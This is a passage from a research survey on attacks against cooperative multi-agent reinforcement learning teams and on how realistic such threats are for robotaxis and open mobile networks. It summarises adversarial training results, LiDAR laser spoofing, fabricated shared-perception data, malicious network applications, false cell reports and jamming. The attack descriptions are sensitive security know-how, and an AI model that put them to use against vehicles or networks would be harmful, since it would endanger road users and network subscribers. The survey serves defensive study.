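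The results are averages over only three training runs. They describe the checkpoint with the best return under the same faults, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. Mguni and colleagues also distinguish the faults they study from strategic attacks, which can adapt to a defence.

### Cutting the team in two

Lee and colleagues built an attacker that tries to reduce how much team members' observations and actions reveal about one another. At the start of each run, it randomly divides the team into two groups. It then blanks out the parts of each member's observation that reveal most about the other group's actions, measured by mutual information. In StarCraft, these are the entries that describe the other group's units. On some steps, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with those that reveal least about what the larger group is doing, which for a marine usually means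 retreating.

The action attacks are infrequent at first. Whenever the team wins at least 80% of its games, the upper limit on their frequency rises by a tenth, so the attacks intensify only when the team can handle the current level.

The researchers compared QMIX teams on the same six SMAC maps. The gradient attack in the table shifts one randomly chosen member's observation at each step. The last column has no attacker, but one randomly chosen unit is missing from the start. The figures are averages calculated from their results for each of the six maps.

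| Team trained against | No attack | Gradient attack | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 74% | 40% | 6% | 25% |
| Gradient attack | 97% | 97% | 61% | 9% | 33% |
| Evolved attackers | 98% | 84% | 64% | 14% | 40% |
| Wolfpack | 98% | 89% | 92% | 14% | 38% |
| Interaction-breaking | 99% | 93% | 86% | 86% | 80% |

Training against one attack gave some protection against others. The gradient attack changes only observations and Wolfpack changes only actions, yet training against either one also helped against the other. But training against either gave almost no protection against the interaction-breaking attack. The Wolfpack-trained team won 92% of its games against Wolfpack but only 14% against interaction-breaking. The team trained against interaction-breaking was robust to every attack in the table, although on four of the six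 maps it did worse against Wolfpack than the Wolfpack-trained team did.

The two attacks differ in strength as well as in kind, so the table can't show which difference matters more. In its designers' tests on 3m, Wolfpack's attacker could attack at four steps per game. The interaction-breaking attacker blanks observations throughout the game and, on the three smallest maps, can override one member's actions at every step. A team trained against the stronger attack may resist the weaker one simply because it is weaker.

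The last column shows that being outnumbered explains much less of the earlier defeats caused by insiders than it seemed to, and that the way the team learned to fight explains more. On 2s3z, where a randomly acting Stalker cut the win rate of Lin and colleagues' team to 3.4%, an ordinary QMIX team with one unit missing won no games. The team with interaction-breaking training won 81.7% with the same four units against the same five enemies. Training could not always make up for missing units, however. On 3m, the best team won only a quarter of its games with two marines against three, and on the four smallest maps no method could cope with two missing units.

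Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in other tests. When ten-member teams gathered food, the interaction-breaking attack reduced an ordinary team's success rate from 97% to 56%, while a team trained with their method stayed at 95%. Under the same attack, MAPPO teams on 8m won 4.7% of games without the method and 95.0% with it.

### Thousands of teams, thirteen disturbances

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a group led from Beihang University took a broader approach. They trained teams without any attacker, then disturbed them in many ways. They combined 18 tasks, 34 versions of the training settings and five random seeds, and tested each of the 3,060 combinations under 27 conditions, for a reported total of 82,620 experiments.

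The tasks are set in four simulated environments modeled on real machines or real data. In six tasks, a pair of robot hands manipulates objects, and in another six, a swarm of small drones flies in formation or around obstacles. Three tasks involve traffic, including lights on a street grid and convoys of cars. In the last three, the team members regulate voltage in a power network. The teams were trained with MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO, an algorithm related to MAPPO for members with different roles.

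Six of the 13 disturbances affect observations. They are random noise, a gradient attack and a learned attack, each applied either weakly to all members or more strongly to one. Six more follow the same pattern but affect actions, using random, worst-rated or learned harmful ones. The thirteenth changes physical properties such as mass and speed, and its result is the worst of 50 variations.

The researchers separate robustness from resilience, which here means recovery. Robustness is the average return while a disturbance $u$ lasts. To measure recovery, they let the disturbance push the team into some state $s_u$, switch it off, and record the return from there:

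$$J^{\text{robust}} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[J(\pi \mid u)\right], \qquad J^{\text{recovery}} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[J(\pi \mid \text{start at } s_u)\right].$$

A robot is robust if it can grip a shelf while its camera is blurred. Recovery is the ability to continue from a bad state, such as lifting a shelf that has already tipped over, with a clear camera. A team may be good at only one of these. It may know what to do from almost any starting point but perform badly under constant noise, or work steadily through noise but never have seen a shelf on its side. Most attack experiments measure only robustness, although an operator who has just shut out an intruder needs the team to recover.

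The 27 conditions are the normal return and the 13 measures of each kind. Under mild disturbances, the teams with the best normal returns were also the most robust and recovered best. This link weakened as disturbances did more damage. MADDPG teams coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO teams coped better with disturbed observations. The researchers suggest this is because MADDPG adds random noise to its members' actions throughout training. If so, the noise acts as mild training against an action attack.

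The study concludes that protection doesn't carry over between kinds of disturbance, or between disturbances to one member and to all. Teams that withstand action noise across all members may fail when a single member has observation noise. A plausible reason is that a robot can see and correct a slip in its actions, but may not know that anything is wrong when its camera is distorted. The team also has to tolerate small errors when everyone makes them, but take over a member's work when that member makes a large error.

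The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, however. The researchers calculated how closely the teams' scores under one disturbance correlated with their scores under another. The correlations were significantly lower between different kinds of disturbance (to observations, to actions or to the physical environment) than between disturbances of the same kind. But these teams had never trained against an attacker. The result shows that robustness which arises by accident in ordinary training tends to be specific to one kind of disturbance, but it is weaker evidence about robustness that designers train for. Lee and colleagues tested trained robustness directly and found that it transferred partially between attacks on observations and attacks on actions.

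The attacks on single members are also partial. When the study disturbs one member's actions, the attacker's policy has a weight of 20% and the member's own policy has 80%. These tests therefore can't show how a team would cope with an insider that has taken over a member completely.

### Gains from ordinary settings

Before training starts, designers choose settings such as the size of the networks and the speed of learning. The study varied 15 of these, one at a time. In nine of the 18 tasks, the settings affected results more than the choice of algorithm did. With the best settings for each task and no adversarial training, the teams improved on average by 52.60% in cooperation, 34.78% in robustness and 60.34% in recovery.

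It usually helped to have the critic learn faster than the policies it evaluates, to use Leaky ReLU in the networks, and to keep the best version of the team seen during training instead of the last. Leaky ReLU is a function that lets a weak signal through for negative inputs, where the standard ReLU lets none through.

Sharing one network among all members often made things worse, particularly in traffic and voltage control, where members need to behave differently depending on their position. Two techniques that many MAPPO implementations use by default, one for estimating how good an action was and one for rescaling the critic's targets, often made things worse too.

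These gains are probably overstated. The researchers picked the version of each team, and the settings for each task, with the highest total score for cooperation, robustness and recovery, then reported gains on those same measures. A team chosen for its scores under 13 known disturbances may do less well under a new one.

Even so, the gains are large enough that a defence could appear much better than its rivals simply because researchers tuned it more carefully. The same settings also improved ERNIE, an existing defence that trains members to react little to small changes in what they observe, by 89.43% in cooperation, 65.83% in robustness and 82.96% in recovery. Mguni and colleagues avoided uneven tuning by using identical settings with and without MARTA. Lee and colleagues did tune the strength of their training attack for each map, but tuning is unlikely to explain a difference as large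 as 86% against 14%.

### Failures without an attacker

A team can also fail to cooperate when nobody disturbs it. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes a quick way to find starting situations where this is likely. Team members that share a reward should expect roughly the same return from the same situation. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong about what the team will do.

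The method suits teams like those trained with deep Q-learning, where every member has a network that estimates the return from each of its actions. If $V_i(s)$ is member $i$'s estimate for its best action in state $s$, the total disagreement is

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| V_i(s) - V_j(s) \right|.$$

For three members that predict 100, 90 and 20, this gives 10 + 80 + 70 = 160. The tester first measures $D$ in 25 ordinary starting situations and sets a threshold that about a tenth of situations exceed. It then runs only the situations above the threshold, and it can discard the rest without simulating them because calculating $D$ takes one pass through each network.

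Gross and colleagues counted a run as a failure if its return fell within roughly the lowest 5% of returns from random starts. In one task, a member that can't move tells another which landmark to visit. When the members were trained separately, random testing produced failures in 5% of runs (1,250 of 25,000). A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the starting positions that led to the worst results, raised the failure rate to 10.8%. Adding the disagreement filter to the algorithm raised it to 22.7% (1,008 of 4,444 runs).

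The filter didn't always help. It made no practical difference in a game about fighting zombies, where starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in return. In one version of a task with three members and three landmarks, filtered random starts failed less often than unfiltered ones (3.4% versus 5.0%). The filter was also less reliable on badly trained teams, whose estimates mean little. A low return also doesn't prove that the members misunderstood each other, since one of them may have played badly.

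This kind of testing also matters for security, because an outsider who can influence where a task starts, for example by parking something in an aisle, could steer the team towards a situation it already handles badly. Training against distorted sensors or hijacked members may not cover that situation. Designers can look for it before deployment using the members' estimates, which an outsider usually doesn't have.

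### What protection costs on an ordinary day

In theory, when there is no attack, a policy that prepares for attacks can't outperform the best possible policy for normal conditions. Preparing often reduces normal performance, as when a robot learns to distrust every partner.

The StarCraft results show this loss in normal performance mainly for the older methods. Training against one learned attacker reduced the average win rate without an attack from 98.7% to 92.5%, and on the map 1c3s5z from 99.1% to 84.0%. Without an attack, teams trained against Wolfpack or interaction-breaking won at least as often as undefended ones. In a SMACv2 battle between mixed teams of five, interaction-breaking training raised the normal win rate from 60.9% to 78.1%. A gain like this means ordinary training had not found the best policy and the disturbances helped the team explore.

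A team with a win rate close to 100% may still be winning more slowly or losing more units, which the win rate doesn't measure. A similarly cautious team in a warehouse would move fewer shelves per hour.

The results of training also depend on how strong the simulated attacker is. On 8m, Wolfpack training worked best when the attacker struck three helpers after the first victim, and learning deteriorated when it struck four. Lee and colleagues likewise found that limiting the smaller group to one member worked best on 2s3z, and that too large a group could make the attack too severe to learn from. Designers may therefore have to train a team against a milder attack than the worst one they fear.

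### An attacker that studies the defence

If training solved the max-min problem exactly, the team's return would be guaranteed against every attacker in $\mathcal{A}$. Message defences that vote over many subsets offer this kind of guarantee when their assumptions hold. Adversarial training with deep networks doesn't, because it only approximates the worst attacker, so the trained team may still have weaknesses that were not found during training.

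The Wolfpack and interaction-breaking papers both tested their defences against attackers built with different random seeds from those used in training, and describe these attacks as unseen. A new seed changes the details of an attack but not its method, and a real attacker can choose the method after studying the defence. These tests therefore give only limited evidence of protection against other kinds of attack.

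A team that withstands the attacks it was tested against can still lose to a later one. Three researchers worked on both Wolfpack and interaction-breaking. In the 2025 tests, the Wolfpack-trained team won between 93.4% and 95.9% of its games under each of the three attacks, averaged over the six maps. A year later, the researchers had an attack under which a team with Wolfpack training won only 14% of its games.

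Xue and colleagues saw a smaller version of this when they retrained an attacker against their frozen message filter and the team's return fell again. A stricter test of any defence would freeze the defended team, train new attackers against it by several methods, and report the worst result. That result would still be only an upper limit on the performance the team can guarantee, since a better attacker might exist.

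How much this matters in practice depends on whether an attacker can get a copy of the team to practise on.

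## Which threats are realistic in autonomous driving?

Companies that run driverless taxis do not appear to use jointly trained teams. In *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Jacobs explains that a Waymo car carries cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The car checks their readings against a detailed stored map. Nothing in that description depends on messages from other cars or a shared reward.

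The cars in a fleet still run the same company's software and rely on the same support staff. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a single recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo cars after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites. According to Spooky (2026), in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan stopped at the same time on the evening of 31 March 2026, and some passengers were stuck inside for up to 90 minutes. A fleet also has a dispatch system, which assigns cars to passengers but doesn't control how a car reacts to the traffic around it.

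Other vehicles cooperate more closely, mostly in trials. In truck platoons, the trucks share speed and braking data so they can follow one another closely. Engineers usually design their controllers by hand. In collaborative perception, cars share sensor data so that each can see past obstacles. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) mentions road trials of the necessary radio technology in Germany, France, the United States and Japan. Collaborative perception is the closest of these to a team that learns to act together, because one neural network may process data from several cars. But the network learns to detect objects, and each car then plans its own driving.

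The damage figures from StarCraft teams therefore can't be applied to robotaxis. But the routes into the system are similar, and security researchers have tried several on cars.

### Lasers aimed at a moving car

The strongest physical evidence comes from Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They built a roadside device that finds a car's LiDAR, tracks it and fires laser pulses at it. Earlier LiDAR attacks had worked at up to 15 metres, on cars that stood still, drove at no more than 5 km/h or moved alongside the attacker.

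Aiming is the hard part, since a one-degree error puts the beam about 1.7 metres off target at a distance of 100 metres. The device uses an infrared camera to find the LiDAR by the light it emits, and a precise motor to keep two lasers pointed at the LiDAR. The parts cost about $2,300. The researchers also used laboratory equipment and a laptop worth about $11,400, but they say a circuit board for $200 to $400 could replace the most expensive instrument.

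To hide an object, an attacker fires so many laser pulses at the LiDAR that it loses the real echoes. Some newer LiDARs resist this with pulse fingerprinting, which sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap and rejects echoes with the wrong gap. Sato and colleagues got around this defense by firing much faster, so that some pulses match the gap by chance. Their device fires this fast only while the LiDAR is scanning the object, which keeps the laser from overheating.

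They tested the device on a private road, where a licensed human driver drove the car towards a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h with and without the attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128 (fingerprinting), no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
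| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it travels before reacting. The attack on the Livox sensor hid the pedestrian until the car was almost that close. With the AT128, the attack worked from further away but had no measurable effect between 20 and 30 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without it. That miss rate also makes the software a poor stand-in for the software in a commercial robotaxi.

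Sato and colleagues then attacked a small self-driving research vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, the device created a false wall, and the vehicle stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The false wall works only against a LiDAR with a predictable scanning pattern, and many newer models randomise theirs. The researchers didn't test a commercial robotaxi, and they accept that robotaxis may have other defences. They warned several companies before publication.

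Attackers can also interfere with sensors using electromagnetic signals, which need less careful aim than a laser. The attack in *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) hid objects from the LiDAR of a moving car in more than 80% of attempts, but the attacker had to stay within four metres and the car drove at less than 10 km/h. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) targets cars that work out their position by matching LiDAR scans to a map. The attacker looks for places where a few false points would spoil the match. In experiments on real ground vehicles, the attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, with all three positioning methods tested. Satellite positioning is an older target, and the survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes successful attacks on commercial civilian receivers.

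The results for cameras are less consistent. daily.dev summarises a study of commercial systems that recognise traffic signs. Some attacks in the study always succeeded against one system's functions but didn't work reliably on others. One reason is that these systems store the signs they have detected, which changes what an attacker has to achieve.

These attacks physically change what a sensor reports, a step that experiments on learned teams left out. But the changes are crude. Andam and colleagues' blind attacker adds a chosen amount to more than half of the numbers that each member receives, whereas Sato and colleagues' device blots out about 20 degrees of one LiDAR's view and follows one car at a time. The device also leaves a distinctive random pattern in the data. Sato and colleagues suggest that a car could learn to recognise this pattern and slow down, though they doubt that adding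 cameras and radar is enough protection at present.

### What a vehicle certificate proves

Connected cars broadcast their position, speed and direction several times a second. IEEE 1609.2, a widely used standard, defines how they sign these messages. An authority gives each approved device secret keys and matching certificates. The car signs every message with a key and attaches the certificate, and other cars check the signature and certificate. A successful check shows that an approved device sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way.

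The certificates don't name the car, and the car switches between many short-lived ones, because anyone with a radio receiver could otherwise follow its movements. However, an attacker who controls a car that holds several valid certificates at once may be able to pose as several cars.

A hijacked car, like a hijacked robot, can send false messages with valid signatures, because the attacker can alter the data before the car signs it. An attacker who has no access to the car may get the same result by spoofing its satellite receiver, so that the car signs a false position. Secure hardware could protect the software that processes the sensor data, but it would not help against a spoofed receiver, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues consider it hard to deploy and open to attacks of its own.

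### False data in shared perception

Cars that share perception can send each other raw LiDAR points, feature maps (the outputs of a neural network's middle layers), or boxes marking detected objects. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested attacks on all three. Their attacker controls one participating car and tries to make another car detect a nonexistent vehicle or miss a real one.

The attacker fakes raw LiDAR points by calculating where its own laser beams would have hit an imaginary car and replacing the real points with those. It fakes feature maps by using gradients, which require the network's weights. Every participating car carries a copy of those weights, so any participant can mount a white-box attack. The attacker prepares each change from the previous LiDAR frame, which gives it about 100 milliseconds, and the calculation takes 89 milliseconds.

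The table gives results from simulated traffic with three to five connected cars, for 300 scenarios of each kind.

| What the cars share | False car accepted | Real car hidden | False cars detected by the defence | Hidden cars detected by the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw LiDAR points | 86.0% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 81.2% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Finished boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% | 80.8% | not tested |

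The test for creating a false car was lenient, since any overlap between the detected box and the intended position counted as success. Hiding a car rarely worked when the cars shared their detected boxes, because only one honest car had to see the hidden car and report it.

The defence, called CAD, has each car share a map of the road that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. If the combined perception shows a car where an honest participant sees empty road, CAD raises an alarm. The paper's abstract reports a 91.5% detection rate and a 3% false-alarm rate, but the detailed results for the attacks are between 81% and 84%. CAD needs at least one honest connected car with a view of the spot. In the simulation, honest cars could see 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. That share would be much lower on a road where few cars are connected.

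Zhang, Jin and colleagues also drove three real cars around a test track, recorded their sensor data and radio traffic, and ran the attacks on the recordings. In one scenario, Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped for a false car, and in another it reported a collision with a car that the attack had hidden. The sensor data is therefore realistic, but no real car braked or crashed because of a false message.

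*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), a later study involving two of the same researchers, uses a smaller falsification. The attacker shifts a real car's apparent position by up to half a metre in each frame, towards the victim's lane. The true and false positions overlap so much that CAD detects little conflict. Over several frames, though, the car appears to the victim's software to be changing lanes, and the victim may brake hard. The attacker can also shift an approaching car's apparent position away from the lane, so that the victim doesn't brake when it should.

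In these driving scenarios, none of the earlier defences the researchers tested caught more than about 13% of attacks. In a simulator where the cars could react, the victim braked without reason in 9 of 12 cases, and the risk of collision rose in 4 of 10 cases of the second kind. The effect was weaker on data recorded from real vehicles, where the victim's software predicted a dangerously close approach in 7% to 11% of scenarios, compared with 19% to 50% of simulated ones.

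Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a defence that compares the cars' feature maps only around objects that could affect the victim's driving. It detected 58% to 84% of the simulated driving attacks and about half of those on real recordings, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a car that checked one object per frame, at ten frames a second, would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, although two earlier filters would reduce the number of checks. The defence works mainly because the attacker multiplies its feature values to outweigh those of honest cars. When the attacker skipped this step, it still moved the detected car close to the intended position in 42% to 68% of simulated single-frame tests, and the defence detected only 9% to 15% of the attempts.

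### Reporting and revoking a liar

Certificates let the authorities exclude a dishonest car, but only if somebody detects it. A receiving car can check whether a reported speed is physically possible, whether two cars claim the same space, and whether the message matches its own sensor data. If a check fails, it can send the suspicious messages to a misbehaviour authority as evidence. ETSI, a European standards body, specifies a service for these reports in TS 103 759.

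The authority compares reports from different cars and decides whether to revoke the sender's credentials. In the American design, it can publish a list of certificates for other cars to ignore. The European system mainly stops issuing new certificates to the car and lets its existing ones expire.

One car's report against another can't establish which of them is lying, just as with robots that accuse each other. Zhang, Jin and colleagues suggest identifying the attacker by majority vote, but they note that this works poorly when honest connected cars aren't in the majority. Small lies are also hard to catch, since shifting a reported position by half a metre passes most plausibility checks. A false car can make the victim brake within seconds, long before an authority has collected enough reports to revoke the attacker's credentials, so revocation mostly prevents repeat attacks.

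### Misleading drivers and hijacked fleets

An attacker may not need to send any data. Li and colleagues suggest that an adversary could drive its own car in a way that misleads others, as their insider misled a group of small robots. This attacker has legal access to the road but would count as an outsider to a robotaxi fleet.

Learning such a policy takes a lot of practice, and the attacker has no copy of the robotaxi's software to practise on. Practising on real robotaxis would be slow, somewhat dangerous for the attacker, and visible to the cars' cameras. Nobody seems to have tested a learned policy of this kind on cars. Simpler behaviour may be enough, as in the insurance fraud that Xu and colleagues describe.

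Merely blocking traffic is even easier. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company magazine, Waymo's cars have learned to stop whenever they can't interpret a situation. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The cars normally request help from remote staff, but so many requests came in at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and people had to remove about 60 cars from the roads manually.

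An attacker who controlled a fleet's servers could cause the same kind of disruption on purpose and choose the worst moment for it. GSMinfo puts Waymo's fleet at more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, so such an attack could cause far more disruption than hijacking one car. The harm an attacker could do beyond stopping the cars depends on which commands the cars accept. An operator can limit that harm by making cars reject software updates without a valid signature, and by keeping the signing key off the servers that distribute the updates.

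No one appears to have publicly demonstrated such an attack on a commercial robotaxi fleet, but researchers have attacked individual cars remotely. In 2015, two security researchers interfered with a Jeep's brakes and transmission through its cellular connection, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

### How far each threat has been demonstrated

| Threat | Strongest evidence | Missing step |
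|---|---|---|
| Hiding objects from LiDAR with a laser | A real car at 60 km/h with a human driver, and a research vehicle driving itself at up to 5 km/h | A commercial robotaxi with all its sensors |
| Shifting a car's LiDAR-based position | Real ground vehicles | A commercial robotaxi |
| False data from a certified car | Simulation, and recordings from real cars | A moving car that acts on the data, and a service in regular use |
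| A learned way of driving that misleads others | Simulation and small robots | Any test on cars |
| Control of a fleet's servers | Malfunctions that show the possible scale | Access to the servers |
| Distorted observations in a jointly trained team | Simulated games and tasks | A jointly trained team on the road |

Laser attacks on LiDAR are the best demonstrated of these threats, but it is doubtful that an attacker would gain much from them. Sato and colleagues suggest that someone might use them to damage the reputation of driverless services, since throwing a rock at a car wouldn't discredit the technology in the same way. The attacker would need to build the device, set it up beside a road and wait for a suitable car, and could affect only one vehicle at a time. Control of a fleet's servers would be far more useful to an extortionist or a hostile state, and gaining it would require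 ordinary network hacking skills but no knowledge of reinforcement learning.

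## Which threats are realistic in communication networks?

The case for cooperation is stronger for neighbouring mobile-phone cells than for robotaxis. A cell is the area that one base station serves, and neighbouring cells often share the same radio frequencies. When one base station raises its power, its users get faster data, but the stronger signal interferes with the neighbouring cell's signal and slows data for users there.

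### Two cells on one frequency

The highest speed at which a user can receive data is

$$r = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{I + N}\right),$$

where $B$ is the bandwidth in hertz, $S$ the strength of the wanted signal, $I$ the interference from other transmitters, and $N$ the background noise.

Suppose each user receives their own base station's signal at 10 times the strength of the noise and the neighbouring station's signal at 5 times. If only one base station transmits, its user gets 3.46 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. If both transmit, each user gets 1.42. Taking turns gives each user 1.73 on average, about 22% more than transmitting together. But if the neighbouring station's signal were only as strong as the noise, transmitting together would give each user 2.58, more than taking turns would. The best arrangement changes as people move around, so researchers want base stations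 to learn it.

They also want to avoid sending every measurement to one central computer. *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management* (2025) gives each cell its own agent and trains the agents to maximise the network's total capacity. In simulation, cells that shared selected experiences while learning did almost as well as cells that shared everything.

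Each member sees only a small part of the network. In *Learning Power Control Protocol for In-Factory 6G Subnetworks* (2025), an access point observes how many command packets are waiting in its own buffer, and learns what to signal to a controller and how to interpret the replies. Such a member can't check what its neighbours report.

### What operators run today

The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator's core systems. Open versions of it have standard interfaces, so operators can add control applications from other companies. Some of these applications, called xApps, run on a near-real-time controller and make decisions within 10 milliseconds to a second. Others, called rApps, run on a slower controller and typically make decisions over minutes to hours.

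rApps are already in commercial use. According to RCR Wireless' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025), AT&T runs an application from another company on its live network. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Verizon, Deutsche Telekom, ETSI* reports that Verizon is rolling out Ericsson's controller nationwide, with rApps from Ericsson and from its own developers. xApps have spread less. TelecomTV's *Verizon adds AI smarts with Qualcomm's RIC* (2025) describes NEC as one of the few vendors to have unveiled a near-real-time controller.

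Machine learning is also moving into base stations. Ericsson (2026) announced large commercial trials with T-Mobile of a neural network that predicts radio conditions and helps schedule transmissions. According to RCR Wireless' *Ericsson AI in RAN*, the system increases download speed by up to about 15%, and full deployment is planned for the third quarter of 2026. Nokia named eight operators that were running proofs of concept or live trials of its system.

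None of this shows that an operator runs a team of jointly trained agents. A neural network that predicts radio conditions can improve one base station without any shared reward, and many rApps can follow fixed policies. The examples of jointly trained cells come from research papers. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), for example, tests learned control on three simulated base stations 35 to 50 metres apart.

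Even a single learning agent can be hard to deploy in a real network. *Cells on Autopilot* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts the settings that determine when phones switch cells. It applies the same settings across a whole district, as operators do today. The researchers were still looking for an operator to test it with, and they leave using one agent per cell to future work.

### What a malicious application could reach

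A third-party application is an insider in the operator's network even if the network has no learned team. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes specifications for open radio networks, analysed this danger in ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025). According to the analysis, xApps can change the behaviour of a cell, a group of phones or a single phone. A malicious or faulty xApp could degrade service in an area or track a subscriber. An attacker who exploits a vulnerable xApp might take over other applications or the whole controller.

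A malicious rApp works more slowly but could affect more of the network. It could interfere with the training of machine-learning models or with the policies that guide the near-real-time controller. A false policy stays in force until someone changes or deletes it, or the near-real-time controller restarts.

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) lists three ways to get such an application installed: a compromised supplier, badly configured permissions, or a forged certificate. Trend Micro's *The Current State of Open RAN Security* reports that, once installed, a malicious xApp can endanger the entire controller.

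The specifications require many relevant controls, including signed applications, authenticated connections, and permissions limited to what each application needs (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026). A dishonest vendor can sign a malicious application, so limited permissions matter more than signatures. For example, an application that can only read traffic figures can't switch off a cell. The alliance says that supply-chain protection and network segmentation need further specifications. Its requirements also don't show how carefully each operator has configured its network.

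Identifying a bad application may be difficult because an attacker could hide sabotage among the conflicts that arise between honest ones. Two honest rApps can work against each other, as when one shuts down a quiet cell to save energy while another sends phones there because it is quiet. According to the alliance's analysis, some conflicts reduce performance without any obvious clash between the settings involved, and the operator may be unable to tell which application took a given action if applications lack unique identities.

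An open radio access network (Open RAN) may involve fewer companies than its name suggests. Dell'Oro Group's *Open RAN, Cloud RAN, and Multi-vendor RAN Set to Follow Diverging Paths* (2026) forecasts that most deployments will keep using radios and processing units from the same supplier. An operator would then have to trust fewer hardware makers, but it could still install third-party applications.

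### False measurements

Earlier experiments on learned teams assumed that an attacker could alter members' observations. This is plausible in open radio networks, where applications exchange measurements through a shared database. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) assumes that a malicious application, or xApp, can read and write to this database. It cites a security study by the O-RAN Alliance, which found that the databases lacked strong authentication or authorisation. The alliance reports tightening its rules on access and data protection in 2025, so newer installations may be harder to attack.

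In that experiment, the attacker replaces letters in network messages with lookalikes from other alphabets. For example, a Cyrillic "С" replaces the Latin "C" in the name of a connection request. A person would see the same word, but the software receives different characters, which can disrupt a detector that looks for unusual messages. The usual attack on a learned team has a limit on how far each number may move, but such a limit wouldn't describe this attacker.

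The attacker may also learn what it needs from the database. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* explains that a malicious xApp could observe both the measurements another application receives and the decisions it makes. This is enough to start training an imitation of that application, the approach Chen and colleagues used against StarCraft teams. *Rogue Cell* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a malicious xApp used gradient methods to slightly change another application's input, reducing the network's capacity and increasing data loss.

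*Rogue Cell* studies a different attacker, a cell that sends false reports about its own performance. The attack targets a traffic-steering xApp, which assigns each phone to a cell. The rogue cell needs no access to the controller's software because cells normally send reports to the controller.

A cell's owner could profit from overstating the cell's spare capacity. Suppose an application sends ten phones to whichever of two cells reports more spare capacity. Cell A has 20 megabits per second to spare and cell B has 30, but A reports 40. The phones go to A and get 2 megabits per second each, when B could have given them 3. A's owner still gains if it earns money for each phone served.

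The researchers propose detecting the lie with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal sequences of reports. It reconstructs unfamiliar sequences badly, so a large error is a warning sign. But A could also have won all ten phones by reporting 31 instead of 40, which might have looked more normal. The operator could also compare reported capacity with the speeds phones get after they move, which would expose A even if its reports looked ordinary.

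*Rogue Cell* is good evidence that a misreporting node can mislead a learned controller, but the controller is a single application serving many cells rather than a team of agents. The result therefore leaves open whether jointly trained cells would be more or less vulnerable.

Routing has a similar weakness. If routers learn to send data through whichever neighbour reports the shortest delay, a router that reports a falsely short delay can attract traffic and then read or discard it. False reports already disrupt conventional routing, which doesn't use reinforcement learning. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan, but its false route announcement spread abroad and took the site offline in much of the world for about two hours.

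### Jamming

A jammer is an outsider that transmits on the victim's frequencies. It needs a radio within range but no password, software or place in the network. Jamming works through the same kind of interference that occurs between neighbouring cells, so it can harm a conventional network as well as a learned one.

Knowing which channel is in use mainly makes jamming more efficient. For example, suppose a user's signal is 10 times as strong as the noise, and a jammer's total power arrives at 20 times the noise. Spreading that power evenly over 20 channels cuts the user's speed by 25%, while concentrating it on the channel in use cuts the speed by 84%.

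A learning jammer can try to predict which channel a transmitter will move to next. If the transmitter always moves to channel 3 after interference on channel 1, for example, the jammer can wait for it there. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (2021) applies adversarial learning to agents that choose both a channel and a transmit power. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Attacks for Multi-Channel Communications* (2022) proposes a group of attackers because real systems often use several channels at once.

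The jammer could also get some of this information from the network. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) studies an attacker that subscribes to the near-real-time controller's analytics and uses them to guide its interference. The standards allow authenticated outside applications to use this service if they have permission. An operator can make targeting harder by publishing less detailed or slightly delayed figures, but a jammer could still listen for busy channels with its own receiver.

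Jamming is a realistic threat, but it doesn't require the team to use learning. An experiment that reports only the damage to learned agents can't show how much their learning contributed to it, so it should also run the same jammer against a conventional network.

### Learning while the network is in use

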